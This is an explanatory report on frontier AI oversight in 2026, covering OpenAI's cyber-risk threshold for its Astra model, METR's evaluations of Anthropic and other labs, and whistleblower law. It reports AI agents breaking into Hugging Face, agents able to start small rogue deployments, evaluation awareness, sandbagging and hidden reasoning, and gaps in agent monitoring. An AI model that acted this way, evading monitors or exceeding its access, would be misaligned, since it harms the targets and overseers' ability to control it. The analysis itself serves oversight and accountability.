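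Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The company listed new controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical. If listing them was enough, the rule hardly required a halt. But the framework calls for safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", and OpenAI had not written that standard. Not For Private Gain says the company was improvising. Without the standard, outsiders could not check whether the new controls were good enough.

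OpenAI did slow down, at what it called "great cost". On 18 August it still had a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs on hold. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

The best-known part of the slowdown, a two-week pause in some training, may have had little to do with the Critical threshold. In August OpenAI linked the pause to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, but in September it wrote that the pause came after the break-in. If the pause began when OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in on 20 July, it ended before OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical.

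Some experts thought OpenAI had already passed the threshold in July. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the Hugging Face attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack but conceded that the definition left room for dispute. Part of it requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. It later confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, but did not give a rating for the other, a more capable unreleased model.

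On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to reflect what it had learned. That is better than keeping an outdated policy, but Astra already existed by then, so OpenAI would write any new standard knowing whether Astra could meet it.

### Honest learning or a way out

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a safety policy. Anthropic wrote its first one when language models were mostly chatbots, before they could use computers and take many actions in a row on their own. It originally promised a full round of tests every three months, but found that this schedule led staff to test often rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. A company that could never correct such a mistake would either keep running bad tests or make only vague promises.

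But a promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when the company would prefer to continue. If a company can rewrite the promise and face only a week of bad publicity, it will keep the promise only when pausing would hurt it less than the publicity would. Outsiders should then treat the policy as a description of current plans, which may be sincere and informative but does little to constrain the company.

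One way to distinguish the two kinds of revision is to ask what the company knew when it made the promise. Anthropic learned from experience that biological tests gave unclear results, so that reason for version 3.0 is convincing, but it could have foreseen that competitors might refuse to pause. Another way is to ask whether the change made the rules stricter or looser. OpenAI's new monitoring rules cost it money and made its practices stricter, so they need much less justification than a change that lets a company do something it had promised not to do.

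Three tests would make a loosened commitment easier to trust.

**Advance notice.** A company could publish any change that loosens its safety policy 60 days before it takes effect, and apply the old wording to every model already in training. Stricter rules could take effect immediately. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. OpenAI may publish changes to its legal framework, and its reasons for them, up to 30 days after they take effect.

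A company that rewrites or disputes a commitment should say what it has learned since making it and provide evidence. Anthropic did this fairly well. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI stated its original intention but offered no proof, although dated drafts of the framework might have settled the matter.

Someone who doesn't profit from a change to a safety commitment should have to agree to it. Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI presents major changes to its legal framework to a board committee. Both arrangements are better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but neither body is outside the company's own governance. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that board. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers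 to define the best standards. That is a good argument against having officials write every threshold, but a reviewer could block or publicly oppose a weaker commitment without writing any thresholds.

These tests may lead companies to make fewer promises, because promises would be harder to withdraw, just as SB 53 encourages companies to put less in their legal frameworks. Applying the tests only to changes that loosen a promise would reduce this effect but not remove it. Under the first test alone, OpenAI would have had to publish its narrower reading 60 days before relying on it for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the meantime, it would have had to either make the case that the model was safe for large-scale internal use or limit that use.

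## Outside evaluators with access to the companies

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a company that tests its models or reviews its evidence. The access given to METR, one such evaluator, has widened quickly. In the summer of 2025 a few of its staff read a draft report that Anthropic shared, and by October 2026 six of them were working in Anthropic's offices. How much outsiders can learn from this access depends on how far the company controls the result.

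### How a review works

The company and the evaluator first agree on terms. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's own argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by planting flaws in safety research. Anthropic and METR signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic already had some influence over the result, because METR was judging an argument that the company had chosen to make.

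The company then hands over documents. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, along with the cuts it planned for the public version. It later shared a draft critique by an internal review team and sample data from earlier tests. The weakness of this step is that evaluators cannot request a document they do not know exists.

METR tried to cover that gap with an "assurance checklist", a set of statements that had to be true for its analysis to hold. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. The broadest was that Anthropic had not held back anything else that researchers would consider essential. A company that wrongly confirms such a statement cannot excuse an omission by saying that nobody asked. METR could not publish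 the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let its employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

Evaluators can interview staff to test a company's written answers. METR asked to question employees who had not seen the checklist answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR could contact them and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published. That person's account matched the answers, but this is weak evidence because one volunteer may know little about most of the items.

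METR's written questions achieved more. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning, as in Google's training error. METR's request for details led Anthropic to look again, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but the company had not checked it carefully enough.

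Evaluators can also run their own tests. METR had already measured the length of tasks the Claude models could complete, but it ran no new tests for the pilot. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software with its own examples of misbehaviour, but decided after consulting Anthropic's researchers that the results would not be useful. Most of the evidence therefore came from Anthropic, including estimates of the computing power used in training, which METR could not verify.

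Next, the evaluator and the company exchange drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. This exchange improves the company's report, but the public sees a milder review than the company's first draft deserved. METR (2026) later addressed this by reviewing both the original draft and the revision of an Anthropic report, publishing both reviews, and recommending the first to readers.

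The evaluator may also assess the company's redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. One redacted passage covered how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. METR asked Anthropic to summarise it, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

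Anthropic read METR's review before publication to check for confidential information and made no changes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disagreed about how much Anthropic could learn from Opus 4's written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some misaligned behaviour might be so simple, or so habitual, that the model would not need to write out any reasoning about it.

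### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 also posed a very low risk of sabotage, again with access to the unredacted text and Anthropic's answers to its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

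Anthropic answered some of METR's objections in private, so readers can follow only part of this argument. METR dropped one objection after the company explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, but the explanation isn't public. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more so about Anthropic's other experiments.

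The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The review points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

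Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them, but not with the colleagues whose answers had implied less risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

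METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating any field of research. METR also warned that AI could greatly accelerate AI research while humans still directed the work, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it made no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if no review had appeared.

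### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could appear publicly, and then wrote the public report.

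In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents in use in February and March could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to find and shut down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to find and shut down within months.

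None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its confidential information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen the same list of four. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

The companies also removed some details that supported METR's main claims. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said it did this because its work depends on good relationships with them. The report is therefore more useful for judging the industry than for choosing between developers.

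### The November assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, METR was working inside companies for weeks at a time. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

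Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, including company equipment, desks and many of the internal tools that its risk assessors use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the findings. It can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

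The first major result came on 5 November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It had put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

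The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

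Someone who saw only the index could reasonably believe that progress had sped up modestly, so METR's confidence in a doubling depends a good deal on evidence it could not publish. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. This counts in favour of its conclusion, because the team had not gone looking for that answer.

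In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

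The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because a doubling is close to the line at which Anthropic's safety policy treats a model as highly capable, though the policy measures progress against an earlier period. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

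Anthropic's sentence in August was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But the company had written down a doubt about the key number and left it out of the public version. That is a failure of candour even if everything it published was true. It falls short of a determined attempt at concealment, because Anthropic gave the private version to an evaluator that was free to point out the difference.

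In November, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company describes the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its speed might help others do the same. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

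A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The committee does not build AI models, so the risk of helping a competitor was indirect. A confidential briefing would have reduced that risk further, but the letter did not offer one.

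### What a statement about redactions tells a reader

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything from the November assessment and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Without that right, readers would have assumed the index was METR's whole case. The wording of such a statement affects what readers can conclude from it.

| Review | METR's statement | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
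|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Redacted material had no large influence on the conclusions | The missing passages probably would not change the verdict | What Anthropic told METR privately |
| May 2026, Anthropic | Anthropic made no redactions to the review | METR's text is complete | Whether Anthropic would have vetoed a harsher review |
| May 2026, four companies | No other important redactions, except where noted | METR thinks its conclusions survive the cuts | Which lesser details are missing, and whether any company left |
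| November 2026 | Anthropic cut most of the most informative evidence | METR could state its main conclusions but not its full case for them | Whether other experts would read the evidence the same way |

The November statement does not show whether the hidden evidence is more alarming than the public evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that a stronger case exists. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

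METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so critics at least know where some of the gaps are. The table is incomplete because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The cuts to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 mattered much less. They removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions, according to Sato, a METR researcher.

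In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Cotra thinks METR came close to making this possible in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In November, readers had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

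Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague for anyone to "verify" or disprove cleanly. If so, evaluators are more useful when they produce new evidence than when they assess a company's argument. METR's November assessment produced new evidence, so the redactions were a serious loss.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR examines companies only by invitation. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each company can still choose which ones to admit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic to be independent. Gyges also thinks that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands,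 and adds as a lesser point that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some people who work at such companies. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company they were auditing, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

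METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it does accept a significant amount of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. METR uses the tokens for its research, so they are not an ordinary fee, but losing them would make its work harder.

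Gyges also traces a $10 million grant, which METR received through a RAND Corporation programme, back to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof. The criticism of METR's social ties is stronger, because METR acknowledges them.

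Others distrust METR over ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to the movement. METR could be too gentle with Anthropic if its staff have friends there, and too quick to find danger if they already believe AI is dangerous. Its record suggests that neither bias controls its findings, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and judged the risk from existing models to be low in every review of the company's reports.

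An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight. Anthropic, however, has likened the new arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, though those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

Evaluators also work to tight schedules and cannot write reviews as fast as models change. By the time METR finished its May review of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had given selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July sixteen weeks after that date. Published reviews therefore usually cover an older model than the one a company is currently training.

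Evaluation awareness makes this delay more serious. In March and May, METR based some of its confidence on the weeks or months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Such evidence does not depend on tests that a model might recognise, but it does not exist for an unreleased model. Evaluators therefore have the least evidence about unreleased models, even though outsiders can learn about those models only through evaluators.

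Secrecy also limits how well evaluators can check their own work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. This leaves few colleagues who can spot a mistake.

Anthropic has tried to get around some of these limits by giving its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, then asking it whether the draft August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and began with a warning that a Claude model was judging Anthropic's assessment. A model can read far more than two or three visitors, but Anthropic trained it and chose its instructions, so its approval is not outside verification.

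### Grading the checks themselves

Readers currently have to study a review's appendix to find out how thorough the review was. To make this simpler to convey, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. The first level is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the fourth is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

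Such labels would stop a company from presenting a light check as a deep one. METR's 2025 pilot, which relied on Anthropic's documents and one interview, would rank near the bottom. The November assessment would rank higher for access, although two and a half full-time staff could not have withstood a determined effort to mislead them. A label would also need to reflect how much of the evidence is public, because deep access helps readers less if most of the evidence stays hidden.

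Accountants already sell different grades of assurance. In a full audit, they test the company's records and give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of serious misstatement. In a cheaper review, they rely mostly on asking questions and comparing figures, and give only "limited assurance".

Financial auditors also take payment from the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that METR avoids. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about as much from advising it as from auditing it, and both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Yet investors rely on audits that companies pay for, because rules limit the client's power over the auditor. A listed company in the United States must have an audit. Its independent directors hire the auditor, which may not own the company's shares, and a public board inspects the auditor's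 work. If the company withholds important evidence, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

Investors don't see most of the evidence behind a financial audit. They accept the result because detailed standards specify what the auditor must check and inspectors can open the auditor's files. The redactions in METR's November assessment would matter less if AI evaluation had similar standards and someone other than Anthropic could inspect the hidden evidence, but neither is true at present. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, says evaluators' methods are still too inconsistent for their results to be easily compared.

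Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence. A simpler step, which would not require waiting for any government, would be to let a second evaluator with the right expertise read the evidence Anthropic removed in November and publish a separate estimate of the acceleration. Besides METR, Anthropic works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. If two evaluators with different funders and friends read the same files and reached similar figures, outsiders would depend much less on METR's judgment, and Anthropic would not have to reveal anything to its competitors.

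## What protects employees who report hidden risks

Employees can report documents they wrote that an outside evaluator wouldn't know to ask for. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. METR and Redwood could not have learned of this from the week of transcripts that OpenAI asked them to examine. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty House Democrats cited it in a letter to Altman on 29 October. The Democrats added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

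Employees matter most when a company's leaders are accused, because leaders decide what evaluators see and what the company publishes. Murati could check Altman's statement about a safety review by asking the company's top lawyer, which no outsider could have done. But employees who accuse their leaders also depend on them for their salary, shares and references.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

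Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

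The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never acted on it. Outsiders could learn little from how few former employees criticised the company, because the agreements gave people a reason to keep quiet whether or not they had seen anything wrong.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after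 those channels had failed.

The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Washington Post, they said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. This charge was more serious than the one about criticism, because an SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

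OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it now uses non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases where both sides promise not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public disclosures, but they exempt reports made inside the company or to regulators. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Google DeepMind researchers bound by nondisclosure agreements were still asking for the freedom to discuss AI risks publicly in November 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

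### Whom an employee may tell

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was meant to fill part of the gap that the letter described. It forbids frontier developers to punish or contractually silence a "covered employee" who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

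The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The clause also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while training a model may not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

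"Illusion" is too strong, though, because an older California law still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California therefore protects more employees who report concealment than employees who report danger, since an employee who reports that a published safety claim is a lie does not have to show that 50 people might die.

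SB 53 also eases the burden of proof somewhat for employees who sue for retaliation. They must show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not over those concerns. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and SB 53's rule on proof would probably not help her, since her concerns were not about a catastrophe.

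The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people, including former employees, contractors, suppliers and those who help someone report. They can go straight to an authority, and they can go public if the authorities do not respond adequately, usually within three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office runs an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. But the directive only covers reports of breaches of EU law, so it does not protect someone who reports a danger that is still legal. A researcher fired in San Francisco may also struggle to use it in a Californian court.

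The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect workers who warn about dangers even when no law has been broken. Current and former employees and contractors could tell regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages, and no contract could waive these rights.

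According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have backed the bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on it between May 2025, when it was referred to a Senate committee, and June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote.

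### One warning, four ways to give it

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen the security alert of 27 June 2026 and concluded that the company's agents would soon break into another company. Her job had nothing to do with safety incidents, she expected the agents to steal code rather than cause deaths, and at first she knew of no rule that OpenAI was breaking.

| What she does | California law | Federal bill, if it passes | EU directive |
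|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the state Attorney General about the danger | Probably does not protect her | Probably protects her | Does not protect her unless OpenAI is breaching EU law |
| Discovers that OpenAI is violating its legal safety framework and tells the Attorney General | Protects her | Protects her if OpenAI is also ignoring a serious danger | Protects her if the violation also breaches EU law |
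| Tells an outside safety group | Does not protect her | Does not protect her | Usually does not protect her |
| Posts a warning on X | Does not protect her | Does not protect her | Protects her only if she reveals a breach and the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act |

Her warning would have been correct, and the break-in began two weeks after the alert. But California law would probably have allowed OpenAI to fire her for giving the warning to the Attorney General, unless she could also point to a broken rule.

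### The researchers OpenAI fired

The third row of the table resembles a real dispute. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

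The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang says an IT error gave her access to an executive's email, and that she opened it by accident and reported this within minutes.

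If the three employees OpenAI fired did share information, the law probably would not protect them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who said California protects disclosures to the government or within the company but not to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect the latter, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

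It is also unclear whether they were exposing a hidden risk. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep secret even if it reveals no danger. People who care about security often use disappearing messages, but the deleted messages may have contained the evidence needed to settle the dispute.

The firings could weaken outside checks whichever side is right. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. An employee who takes over such a role may now answer only what the evaluator asks. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, colleagues are "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty, without revealing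 secrets, by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

### What company policies promise

A company can protect more disclosures than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scored the nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, from 0 to 10. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy, and Anthropic's published policy covers only violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google and Meta described theirs in answers to the institute's surveys. The other five companies averaged 1.0 or less.

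| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting that allows investigators to reply | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
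| Protection for reporting risks to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media when other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The averages don't show some differences that matter for concealment. Anthropic protects employees who report deception but scored zero for a separate channel for reports against its leaders. OpenAI has such a channel but scored only 2 for protecting employees who report deception. A zero can mean that the institute found no information.

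OpenAI's survey answers support that low score. Asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers, it selected broken laws, violations of its safety framework, credible safety concerns and pressure to compromise safety. It did not select misleading communications to outsiders or gaps between public claims and internal practice. The other two companies that answered selected both. An OpenAI employee could still report a misleading claim, but would have to argue that it broke the law or raised a safety concern.

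OpenAI also answered that its policy "broadly" protects disclosures to external parties, which in the survey included journalists and civil-society groups. But it cited protection only for reports to agencies that enforce laws. It left former employees off its list of people protected from retaliation, although Kokotajlo's case was about what the company could do to people who left.

Google has the best scores, but the public cannot read the policy on which they are based. Its score of 10 for media disclosures is hard to reconcile with researchers asking to be released from nondisclosure agreements. The protection may apply only after other channels have failed, or staff may not trust it.

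Meta drew the sharpest criticism. The institute called its policy scores "reasonable" but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The agreement binds Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. After Meta took her to arbitration, an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The case is not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably conclude from it that criticising the company risks large fines.

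Meta told the institute that it was developing a process for employees to report AI risks, anonymously if they choose. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless Meta adds an exception, an employee's report accusing the Chief AI Officer of hiding a risk would go to that officer. SB 53 requires such an exception for accused officers and directors when a company shares covered employees' anonymous reports.

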